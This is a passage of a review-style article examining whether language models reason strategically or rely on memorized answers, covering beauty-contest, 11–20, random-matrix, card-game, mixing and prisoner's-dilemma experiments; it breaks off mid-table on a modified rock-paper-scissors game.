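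In the two-player contest, the models chose low numbers, but Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the models' explanations correctly showed why 0 is a weakly dominant strategy. A weakly dominant strategy is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. The target is two-thirds of the average, so if the players choose a and b, it is (a + b)/3. This is below the midpoint between the two numbers, (a + b)/2, and therefore closer to the lower one, so the lower number always wins. Choosing 0 can tie but never lose, and a player who sees this does not need to predict what the opponent will choose.

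The models seem to have applied the method for larger groups, guessing what the other player would guess, to a two-player game where it is unnecessary. If their written explanations reflect how they chose, this fits a learned routine better than a fresh analysis of the payoffs. But most people also miss the shortcut of choosing 0. Of the 72 students in Barak and Costa-Gomes' experiment, only 6 chose 0 in both of their two-player contests, and another 10 chose it in one. In Kader and Lee's data, o1 chose 0 or nearly 0 almost every time in the two-player contest, which gave it a tau of 7.09. That figure is hard to interpret because a player who notices the shortcut doesn't reason about the other player's guess at all.

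The five models' guesses also depended on the kind of person they were asked to play. When Alekseenko and colleagues asked a model to answer as someone who does badly on tests of careful thinking, or as someone who is angry, its guesses were higher, as such people's guesses are. An estimate of depth therefore applies to the combination of a model and a prompt, and Kader and Lee asked their models to answer as a human.

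### One family of models at six sizes

Alekseenko and colleagues also compared Llama models of different sizes and found that the largest guessed close to 0, while the smallest guessed as high as people or higher. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined size more closely with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, using versions with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Each model played a one-shot two-thirds contest with 18 players. At most temperatures, guesses fell as the models grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, except in the 3-billion model.

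To save memory, people often run models with their weights rounded to fewer digits. The 3-billion model guessed about 44.5 with eight-bit weights but about 0.91 with four-bit weights, which corresponds to roughly ten steps of reasoning on the level-k scale. Rounding a small model's weights surely does not make it reason ten steps ahead, so its near-equilibrium guess was a malfunction.

The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. That is less than one step down from 50, but it is also the second step in the argument that starts from 100 and rules out numbers that are too high. The model may have worked through that argument and stopped there, or it may have picked up the number from a text containing it. Either way, it looks like a weaker reasoner than the 14-billion model on the level-k scale.

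Raising the temperature spread a model's guesses around one number but did not produce separate clusters like those in human data, so 100 replies from one model may not represent 100 people. The intervals Kader and Lee get by resampling such replies measure how consistent one model is under one prompt, and a very narrow interval may only mean that the model repeats itself.

Teo's main claim is that models are "static" level-k players, meaning that each retrieves a level that training has tied to the type of game and keeps it. The one-shot beauty contest cannot show that a level stays fixed, so that part of the claim depends on a public goods game, in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so contributions benefit the group but leave the contributor worse off. In the human data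 Teo used, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while at every model size they rose slightly on average. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as the theory of repeated games predicts. But at all temperatures except one, it did not contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt said it was the last. Teo concludes that the model responded to the type of game but ignored how far the game had progressed.

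This is fair evidence of habit, but weak evidence about depth of reasoning. In a single round, keeping every token is the dominant strategy, so players at level 1, 2 or 3 would all contribute nothing. Steady contributions may instead come from a learned preference for cooperation, and Teo found that models trained to follow instructions started out more generous than models with only pre-training. However, the 32-billion-parameter model did respond to the other players, giving more when Teo stated that they would give more. The newer and larger models in Kader and Lee's ten-round contest also changed their guesses a lot from round to round.

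### Guessing against recorded players

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model predicts people, by having it compete with them. It uses records from MobLab, a platform that runs economic games, mostly for classes. The model is given the averages from earlier rounds of a real two-thirds contest and picks a number for the next one. It wins if it comes closer to the target than the people who actually played.

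None of the 20 models won often. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, won 16 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 10 percent and GPT-5.4 8 percent. Whether 17 percent is a good result depends on group size. A player no better than the rest would win about 9 percent of the time in a group of eleven and 20 percent in a group of five. The comparison between models does not depend on group size. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, won more often than OpenAI's newer reasoning models, so extra reasoning evidently did not help them predict people.

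Their opening guesses may explain why. Huang and colleagues also gave the models only the rules, asked repeatedly for a first-round number, and measured how far the guesses would have to move, on average, to match people's. The distance was 35.5 points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 34.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.1 for Claude Opus 5, and 18.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a model always answers 0, the distance equals the average human guess, which tends to be in the thirties, so OpenAI's models were probably answering 0 nearly every time.

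The models could describe how people play more accurately than their own choices suggested. When Huang and colleagues asked them to describe how a whole population would choose, instead of making one choice at a time, GPT-5.6 Sol's average distance from the human data across all the games in the benchmark fell from 24.9 to 6.5. Given only the rules of a game, it tended to produce something like the textbook solution. Either a habit of answering game theory questions the way textbooks do or a sensible reading of the prompt would have this effect, if a model takes a bare statement of the rules as a request for the solution in the second case.

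### What the numbers cannot show

A player's messages can suggest a different depth of reasoning than the number they choose. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) classifies players by the messages they send to their teammates. Its examples of level 2 include a player who expects some people to say 90 and others to respond with 60, and who therefore proposes a number between 40 and 60. If that player's team said 50, a program using only the number would put the team at level 0, even though the player reasoned two steps ahead from a starting point of 90.

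Some games cannot separate the levels. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a game in which two players divide a pile of items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pile. The best response to any claim is to claim everything that is left. A level-1 player therefore claims what level 0 leaves, and a level-2 player claims what level 1 leaves, which is the same as level 0's claim.

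Zhang and Sarkar built games in which each level of reasoning, up to at least the ninth, leads to a different action. In one, five players sit in a ring and the right answers are 20, 17, 14, 11 and 18, so a model cannot get them all by repeatedly subtracting 3. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models mostly found the right action, and their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from miscalculating a best response. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 earlier moves, their accuracy fell sharply.

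Models from 2026 can thus carry out many steps of strategic reasoning in games whose answers they are unlikely to have seen, at least when the prompt indicates how many steps to take. This does not show that they do so in an ordinary beauty contest, because accounts of that game print the answers 33, 22 and 0 alongside the reasoning behind them. A model could reply 22 because it memorized the number or because it multiplied 50 by two-thirds twice. Its estimated depth would be the same either way, however many replies a researcher collected.

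## Play in unfamiliar games and randomly generated payoffs

Researchers can reduce the role of memory by testing models on games that require the same reasoning as famous ones but whose answers the models are unlikely to have read. Some pick a game with a small literature, some describe a well-known game in new words, and others have a computer draw the payoffs at random, so that nobody can have published the solution. If a model does well in famous games but not in unfamiliar ones that are no harder, it probably remembers the famous games. Few experiments, however, match the difficulty of the two closely.

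### Shallow play in the 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 game because it tests the same step-by-step reasoning as the beauty contest but is much less well known. Between February and April 2024, they ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models that are now long out of date: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and four of Meta's Llama models. Most models usually asked for 20 (level 0) or 19 (level 1), while people most often ask for 17 (level 3). GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. GPT-3.5 was the main exception, with requests at every level. Kader and Lee later found shallow play in this game even among reasoning models that had understood the rules.

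In August 2024 Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to recite the instructions for both games. The models recited the beauty contest correctly in 75 to 100 percent of their replies, but the best score on the 11–20 game was 2.9 percent, by Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers had already found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, so models seemed to reason deeply only in the game they could recite.

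This pattern suggests that memory helped but does not prove it, because the two games differ in more than fame. In the 11–20 game, a player can always take a safe 20 shekels, and each step down gives up one of them for certain. The beauty contest has no safe choice, and a lower guess gives up no guaranteed money. A cautious player could therefore look like a shallow reasoner in the 11–20 game and a deep one in the beauty contest without remembering either. The recall test, which supplied only a game's name, is also an imperfect measure of what a model remembers. A model could recite the rules of the beauty contest without knowing the usual winning guess, or it could have read about the 11–20 game without learning its name.

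A causal test would change what a model has read about a game without changing the game. Gao and colleagues came close to this in two further experiments. When they gave GPT-4 access to Arad and Rubinstein's original article, its average request fell from 19.0 to 18.5. They also trained GPT-4o on 108 answers that matched the original players' choices and included reasons, after which its requests were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Exposure to published results can therefore make a model's play look human, but this doesn't show that exposure produced the earlier beauty contest results.

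Worked examples had a large effect too. When the prompt included three sample answers with reasons, the models' requests clustered around the sample numbers, whether these were 18 to 20 or 11 to 13. Claude 3 Opus, which otherwise asked for about 19, averaged 17.1 after the high examples and 13.9 after the low ones. GPT-3.5 asked for 14 every time after the low ones. A request of 14 is the best response only to 15, which was not among the examples, so GPT-3.5 may just have continued the series 11, 12, 13. These results make it more likely that the two worked examples in Kader and Lee's beauty contest prompts influenced the models' guesses.

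The models also had to give a reason with each request. GPT-4's stated reason was that asking for much less than 19 would lower its sure payment without guaranteeing the bonus, which Gao and colleagues interpret as loss aversion. In the costless variant, which Kader and Lee also used, going below 19 costs nothing extra, so loss aversion is no longer a reason to avoid lower numbers. GPT-4 still asked for 19 every time, so its stated reason probably did not determine its choice. The choice could still come from one step of reasoning, since 19 is the best response to 20 in both versions.

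Some answers came from misreading the rules. Both Claude 3 models sometimes explained a request of 20 by claiming that a player gets the bonus for asking for one shekel more than the other, when the rule is one shekel less. A program that converts requests into levels would put these answers at level 0, even though the model's reasoning took the opponent into account but reversed the rule. GPT-4 asked for 19 when prompted in English and almost always for 20 when prompted in Chinese, which is hard to explain if it was calculating from the payoffs.

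### The beauty contest in disguise

*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) reworded the instructions for a two-player version of the famous beauty contest game so that models would rely less on published analyses. Two Claude 3.5 models and two GPT-4o models played 25 rounds each. Their average guesses ranged from 11.2 for GPT-4o to 29.7 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. No model ever chose 0, a choice that cannot lose in a two-player contest. In an earlier experiment with people, about 10 percent of students and 36 percent of professionals chose it.

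Trencsenyi and his coauthors suspect that the models' training text, which deals mostly with larger contests, had biased them towards reasoning about the other player's guess. If so, the disguise failed to stop the models from relying on learned habits. But requiring each model to predict the opponent's number before choosing its own may also have hidden the shortcut. The right answer is also in some doubt. Under the paper's formal definition, players earn more the closer they are to the target, whoever wins, so the best response is half of the opponent's number. If the prompts followed that definition, the models were right to avoid 0. The experiment had no undisguised version for comparison, so it can't show what difference the new wording made.

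### Random payoff matrices

In a paper published in May 2026, Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model with 9 billion weights, on games with no story. A program fills a matrix with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the model has to state equilibrium probabilities for both players of the resulting zero-sum game.

Suppose that Row's payoffs in such a game are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

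In every cell, one of the players would gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. If Column plays the first column with probability q, the top row earns Row an average of 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2, and the bottom row earns 1 − 4q. Row mixes only if the two are equal, which requires q = 0.3. By the same method, Column mixes only if Row plays the top row with probability 0.4. The equilibrium is therefore (0.4, 0.6) for Row and (0.3, 0.7) for Column, and Row loses 0.2 per game on average.

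A model might answer that both players should mix evenly. Against Column's even mix, the top row earns 1 and the bottom row −1, so Row can earn at most 1. Against Row's even mix, the first column gives Row 0.5 and the second −0.5, so Column can hold Row to −0.5. The exploitability is the difference, 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. To compare games with different stakes, Nie and colleagues divide this by twice the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The gap here is 7, which gives 1.5/14, or 0.107. They count anything below 0.10 as a success, so the even mix narrowly fails. This standard is lenient, because the two players in a passing answer could together still gain almost a fifth of the payoff gap.

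These are the percentages of games in which at least one of four answers met the standard:

| | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three worked examples | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Always mixing evenly | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximin rule | 72 | 74 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on solved games | 100 | 97 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on exploitability rewards | 85 | 66 | 37 |

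The model scored 34 percent on 2×2 games, which is how often at least one of four independent answers would succeed if each had only a 10 percent chance.

The maximin rule is a useful comparison because it involves no mixing. Row picks the row whose worst payoff is highest, and Column picks the column in which Row's best payoff is lowest. In the game above, Row would pick the top row and Column the second column. Row could then gain 3 by switching rows, so the rule fails to find an equilibrium in this game. But about two-thirds of random 2×2 games have a pure equilibrium, and the rule always finds it in those games. Qwen3.5-9B scored less than half as well as the rule on 2×2 games. Even a score of 72 percent would not have proved much, since a model could reach it just by comparing worst cases.

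Nie and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the answers to named games, where they report perfect accuracy, and cannot compute new ones. The model clearly couldn't solve the new games, but comparing its results on the two kinds of game overstates the role of memory. A player of the prisoner's dilemma only has to name an action, whereas this test requires exact probabilities for two players. The answers also had to be in a strict data format, with no room for written working, and a person who knew the method might also do badly without pencil and paper. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a usable answer only 8 percent of the time and succeeded in about 1 percent of games. Nie and colleagues don't count this result as a test of its reasoning.

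The worked examples are more informative, because the task and the format stayed the same. Adding three solved games to the prompt cut success on 2×2 games from 34 to 10 percent, a drop that chance alone would be unlikely to produce in 50 games. A model that was calculating should have done better after seeing the method, or at least no worse. Nie and colleagues think the examples made the model match templates, much as the answers of Gao's models had drifted towards the sample numbers.

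After training on 2×2 and 3×3 games with computed solutions, the model succeeded in 61 percent of 5×5 games, or 33 percent counting only its first answer. Before training, none of its first answers to 5×5 games had succeeded. It had never trained on games of that size, so it must have learned something more general than a list of answers. In another version of the training, Nie and colleagues rewarded answers with low exploitability and never showed the model a solution. Success on 5×5 games averaged 37 percent, but the three training runs reached 58, 40 and 14 percent, so learning by trial and error was unreliable.

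Nie and colleagues tested what the trained models had learned by changing the payoff matrices in ways that should not affect the solution. Shuffling the rows and columns only reorders the correct probabilities, and adding 5 to every payoff or doubling them all leaves the probabilities the same. The quality of the trained models' answers, scored from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.054 on average. This is good evidence that the models did not depend on where a number stood in the matrix, although 0.054 is more than half the margin between a perfect answer and a failure. The tests covered only trained models, so the results don't show how the original model chose.

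The trained models could also ignore useless actions. Nie and colleagues hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 matrices by adding actions that a rational player would never use. The model trained on solved games succeeded in 95 percent of these padded games but in only 1 percent of fully random 12×12 games. However, the added rows contained only payoffs lower than any in the original game, so the model could have learned to skip rows of very low numbers without comparing actions in general. It probably learned an approximate method that works in small games and that it applies afresh to each new matrix.

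Older open models also struggled with random games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports results from 48 random 2×2 games. Depending on the model, play was close to an equilibrium in 0 to 42 percent of the games.

### Newer models in generated games

Larger matrices are not always harder for newer models. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, on generated two-player games with 2 to 10 actions per player. Scores showed no clear decline as the games grew. But the score compares the two players' combined earnings with what they would earn at an equilibrium, and the prompt states that the other player is the same model. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scores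 highest, although it is not an equilibrium. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether the models can find an equilibrium.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better test. Its program generates two-player card games with betting, hidden cards and unusual rules. In one of them, players have three cards each from a deck of eight, may pay to peek at an opponent's card, and lose points for every king they hold at the end. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. Nine played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September.

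Shadarevian and his coauthors could compute the equilibrium for 27 of the games, and ten of the models played against it. The five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal. A player can break even without playing the equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, always showing heads breaks even against an opponent who mixes heads and tails equally. But in games as complicated as these, a player who breaks even has avoided nearly all the moves that would lose chips.

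They also scored individual decisions by checking whether another move would have earned more if both players followed the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a best move in 99 percent of its decisions, and this rate hardly changed as the games got harder. Even the weakest models chose a best move 89 percent of the time in the easiest third of the games, which shows that many of the decisions were easy, but their rate fell to 69 percent in the hardest third. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so nobody knows how close GPT-6 Astra comes to perfect play in those.

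Familiarity with poker is unlikely to explain the strong models' lead in new games, although some of these games resemble poker and the models have read a great deal about it. If the models relied on that knowledge, the strong ones should have the biggest advantage in the games most like poker. Shadarevian and colleagues found no such pattern after accounting for the games' complexity. The models also ranked much the same in ten generated card games without betting. General knowledge about bluffing and planning could still help in all of these games.

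The clearest evidence of calculation comes from an experiment in which the opponents were computer programs. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other players received the rules either with or without the opponent's strategy. In five games with exact solutions, Shadarevian and colleagues scored each result from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the strategy and 0.81 without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. Llama 3.3, an older model, scored 0.53 in both conditions. Neither the games nor the opponents' strategies existed when the models were trained, so the stronger models could not have remembered the best responses and must have worked them out from the rules and the description of the opponent.

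A model could calculate the equilibrium correctly and still lose. In one three-card game, one player is known to hold the queen, and the other holds a king or a jack. In equilibrium, a player with the king always bets and a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13, which leaves the player with the queen indifferent between calling and folding. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this in their written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra then lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called with the queen. The bluff was reasonable because GPT-6 Astra had no information about its opponent, but it failed because Llama 3.3 did not play the equilibrium strategy. Guessing 0 in a beauty contest against students loses for the same reason.

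### Calculating a mix and then choosing one action

Even the strongest models did not randomize as the equilibrium requires. Shadarevian and colleagues repeated the same prompt ten times at points in a game where a player should randomize, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9 percent of those points. An opponent who knew this could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal, so being predictable mattered little in these games, although predictable players lose much more in matching pennies.

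Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, examined the problem with a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. Row wants to match Column, pairing Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and the payoffs in units of a base prize are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Column's payoffs do not depend on k, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time to keep Column indifferent, however large k is. Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Few people find it intuitive that raising Row's prize changes only Column's equilibrium strategy. In an earlier experiment, 96 percent of human players chose Top when k was 8.

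Six models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did the same. With reasoning, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when k was 8. This is far from equilibrium, but it can be a best response. Top has a higher expected payoff than Bottom when Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and GPT-6 Luna, playing as Column, chose Left 23 percent of the time.

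The models' written reasoning shows that they often could find the equilibrium but did not play it. Foster read a random sample of replies. In all 16 from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 in which Claude Haiku 5.5 played Column, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 compared the equilibrium to flipping a coin, wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Picking an action this way is not a mistake in a single game against an opponent who mixes correctly, because both actions then have the same expected payoff. But if every copy of a model settles on the same action, anyone who has played one copy can exploit the others.

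Models also fail to mix when they are given the probabilities. Foster told them to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, with no opponent or prizes. When the two probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned before answering chose the more likely letter almost every time. A tool that supplies random numbers solved this problem for all six models. In the game, the tool brought Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna so close to equilibrium that an opponent could gain nothing detectable by exploiting their play. Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7 percent of its decisions when k was 4 or 8, and it continued to favor Top when playing as Row.

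When k was 2, the payoffs gave Row no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4 reasoned before each of its 1,440 choices as Row and always picked the action listed first. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose Top exactly 50 percent of the time. This matched the equilibrium share, although Gemma 4 never randomized between the actions.

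## Renamed actions, new stories and altered payoffs in well-known games

A model may play a famous game better than an obscure one because the famous game is more familiar or because the obscure one is harder. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by taking a famous game and changing only the names of the actions, the story around them, or the payoffs. If the game has one best action, a player who calculates should still choose it under a new name, but should switch when new payoffs make a different action best. The effect of a new story is harder to interpret because the story may change what the player wants or expects others to do.

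### Four games in five stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, varied both the payoffs and the story. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, all long since replaced, on four games. Every game used the same four payoffs, 10, 5, 3 and 2, in a different arrangement. Row's payoffs were:

| | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Row defects | Both defect |
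|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's delight, cooperating is the dominant strategy. In snowdrift, also known as chicken, the best response is to do the opposite of what the other player does.

The players in the five stories were diplomats at a summit, chief executives, industry leaders choosing an environmental policy, colleagues hoping for promotion, and friends. The actions were always called C and D. Each model played every combination of game and story 300 times, making 6,000 choices in total. The models were asked to think carefully but could answer only with a single letter, so this was direct prompting in practice.

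Lorè and Heydari then predicted each model's choices from the game and the story, and measured how much worse the predictions became when they left one out. For GPT-4, a game mattered on average about three times as much as a story (0.158 against 0.049). For GPT-3.5, a story mattered about three times as much as a game (0.008 against 0.0025), but both figures were tiny because the model mostly defected whatever the prompt. LLaMa-2 was in between, with 0.056 for games and 0.046 for stories.

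GPT-3.5's habit of defecting sometimes looked like equilibrium play. In the mixed equilibria of snowdrift and the stag hunt, each player defects with probability 5/6, and GPT-3.5 defected at close to that rate. But it also often defected in the prisoner's delight, where cooperating pays more whatever the other player does, and when asked to explain one of these defections, it wrote that 2 points was more than 3.

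GPT-4 responded to the payoffs, but perhaps only to the largest one, 10. Outside the story about friends, it mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and mostly defected in the other two games. A player who always picked the action that might earn 10 would do the same without considering the opponent. GPT-4's choices in these four games therefore cannot show whether it calculated a best response or just picked the action with the largest possible payoff. Its explanations suggest a mixture of recall and calculation. It called the stag hunt "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma", but still chose to cooperate because both players would see the benefit of earning 10 each.

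### When a story is a good reason to change

In the story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the story changed. If a player expects a friend to cooperate with probability q, cooperating in the stag hunt earns an average of 10q + 2(1 − q) and defecting earns 5q + 3(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 1/6. A story that makes the other player seem more trustworthy is therefore a good reason to cooperate. In snowdrift, the same calculation favors defecting when q is above 1/6, and in the prisoner's dilemma defecting is always better. Trust in the friend cannot explain GPT-4's cooperation in those two games if the model was only maximizing its own points.

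Lorè and Heydari changed the player's goal along with the setting, so the model may have been pursuing something different in each story. The prompt about friends called for the choice that was best for the friendship and fitted the player's own values, while the one about chief executives called for the largest profit.

People respond to stories too. Lorè and Heydari cite a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross in which people chose differently depending on whether the experimenters presented the game as a Wall Street venture or a community one. Sensitivity to a story doesn't show that a person or a model can't reason. The evidence for habit is stronger when a model's choices don't change with the payoffs. In the story about colleagues, GPT-3.5 defected at statistically indistinguishable rates in all four games, although the best action differed between them.

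### The order of the actions

The order of the actions in a prompt changes neither the player's goals nor the payoffs. In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) tested whether this order affected GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 8B in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The prompts labelled the actions A and B and did not name the games. The researchers varied which action came first, which one meant cooperating, and whether each player cared about their own gain or the common gain. This gave 16 prompts per game, and each model answered each prompt 100 times with written reasoning and 100 times without it.

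Order had a large effect on most of the models. In the stag hunt, when they answered without reasoning, they chose action A in these percentages of replies:

| | A listed first | B listed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 50 |

GPT-4o picked whichever action came second about three-quarters of the time. Writing out its reasoning first reduced this preference, but the model still chose the second action 73 percent of the time when that action was B and 57 percent when it was A.

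Herr and colleagues also compared prompts that worked with a model's biases and prompts that worked against them. In both games, GPT-4o made the right choice about 34 percentage points less often when the prompt worked against its biases. Reasoning narrowed this gap for three of the models but widened it for GPT-4 Turbo, whose gap in the prisoner's dilemma grew from 5 points to 28.

A sensible explanation is weak evidence of how a model chose, as one pair of replies shows. Two prompts described a stag hunt with the same payoffs but swapped action labels, and the model picked B both times. When B meant hunting the hare, its stated reason was that a hare guarantees at least 2 points. When B meant hunting the stag, its stated reason was that two stag hunters get 5 points each, the most possible. Either reason can justify a choice in the stag hunt, which has two equilibria. But because only the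 labels changed, the model may have picked B first and produced a reason afterward.

Herr and colleagues suggest that attraction to large payoffs also explains why earlier researchers found that models cooperate. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote out its reasoning, it cooperated in 67 to 72 percent of its replies in the prisoner's dilemma, although only half of the prompts told it to care about the common gain. Their explanation is plausible, but a learned preference for cooperating would produce the same figures.

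### From the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt

In a larger experiment, *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed the names and the payoffs separately and then together. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025.

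Each model played the prisoner's dilemma for 16 rounds and rock-paper-scissors for 24, against a copy of itself and against four simple programs. Some prompts asked only for a move, some asked the model to think step by step, and some asked it to consider several perspectives. A variant of each prompt took a majority vote over three or five replies. Most results average only five games, or two with voting. Replies were limited to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for reasoning in the reply, even with the step-by-step prompt.

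In this prisoner's dilemma, each player got 4 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 6 and the other got 1. Swapping the 4 and the 6 turns the game into a stag hunt. Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the stronger models handled new names well, but that new payoffs exposed larger failures.

The captions on some of their results appear to be wrong. Two players who cooperate for all 16 rounds earn 64 points each with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and 96 with the stag hunt payoffs. Yet the results labeled as a change of names alone show full cooperation and 96 points, and those labeled as a change of both names and payoffs show 64. The scores reveal which payoffs each game really used. Sorted that way, these are the percentages of moves, rounded to the nearest 10, in which models cooperated with a copy of themselves, using the plain prompt:

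| | Dilemma payoffs, usual names | Dilemma payoffs, stag hunt names | Stag hunt payoffs, under two sets of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 (both modes), Llama 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 30 | 60 and 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 0 | 0 | 60 and 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 20 and 30 |
| Mistral Large | 80 | 70 | 70 and 100 |

New names made little difference to most models. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking cooperated half as often under the stag hunt names, but its results varied so much from game to game that the drop may be due to chance.

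The models that most consistently scored 96 under the new payoffs, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, had cooperated just as fully in the prisoner's dilemma. Georgousis and colleagues treat a score of 96 as a sign that a model had adapted to the new incentives, but these models didn't need to change anything to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, which the paper counts among the less stable models, changed most clearly. With the plain prompt, it almost never cooperated when defecting was dominant in a single round, under either set of names, and it usually cooperated once the payoffs rewarded it. A player who calculates from the payoffs would behave this way, but with the prompt that asked for several perspectives, the model cooperated in about 60 percent of its moves even in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

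Total points are a poor measure of reasoning here. The prompts did not give the number of rounds, so players could cooperate throughout the prisoner's dilemma and still be in equilibrium. They would also be in equilibrium if they defected throughout either game.

One of the four programs is a cleaner test because it alternates between defecting and cooperating whatever the model does. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the best response is to defect every time, which earns 8 × 6 + 8 × 2 = 64 points. With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking averaged 63.4 and DeepSeek R1 averaged 62.6, while Llama 3.3 averaged 52.0 because it cooperated half the time. New names lowered Claude's average only to 59.4 and DeepSeek's only to 62.2.

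With the stag hunt payoffs, the best response is to match the program's move in every round, which again earns 64. A player who ignores the pattern gets 56 by always cooperating and 48 by always defecting. DeepSeek R1 averaged between 46.5 and 49.0 under every prompt and cooperated in at most 20 percent of its moves. It still mostly defected, which had been the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma. Missing the pattern would not justify this, because even against an opponent who cooperates at random half the time, cooperating earns 3.5 per round on average and defecting earns 3. A very cautious player might still prefer to defect, since defecting earns at least 2 and cooperating can earn as little as 1.

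The other models did not do much better. Across both versions of the stag hunt and all the prompts, only two of the 96 average scores against this program were above 56. Some models may have cooperated or defected at the wrong moments because they were trying to influence an opponent that could not respond.

Another program plays the equilibrium of a single round. It always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it appears to have used the mixed equilibrium, cooperating a third of the time. Against that mix, both actions earn an average of 8/3 points per round, or about 43 over 16 rounds, which is where the models' scores clustered. If the program had always defected, no model could have scored more than 32. Georgousis and colleagues describe the models as slow to understand this program after the payoffs changed, but it no longer had a pattern for them to exploit.

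### Rock-paper-scissors with a bigger stake

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the stake when rock meets paper, so that paper wins 3 points from rock and every other win is still worth 1. Row's payoffs become:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 0 | −1 |
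| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

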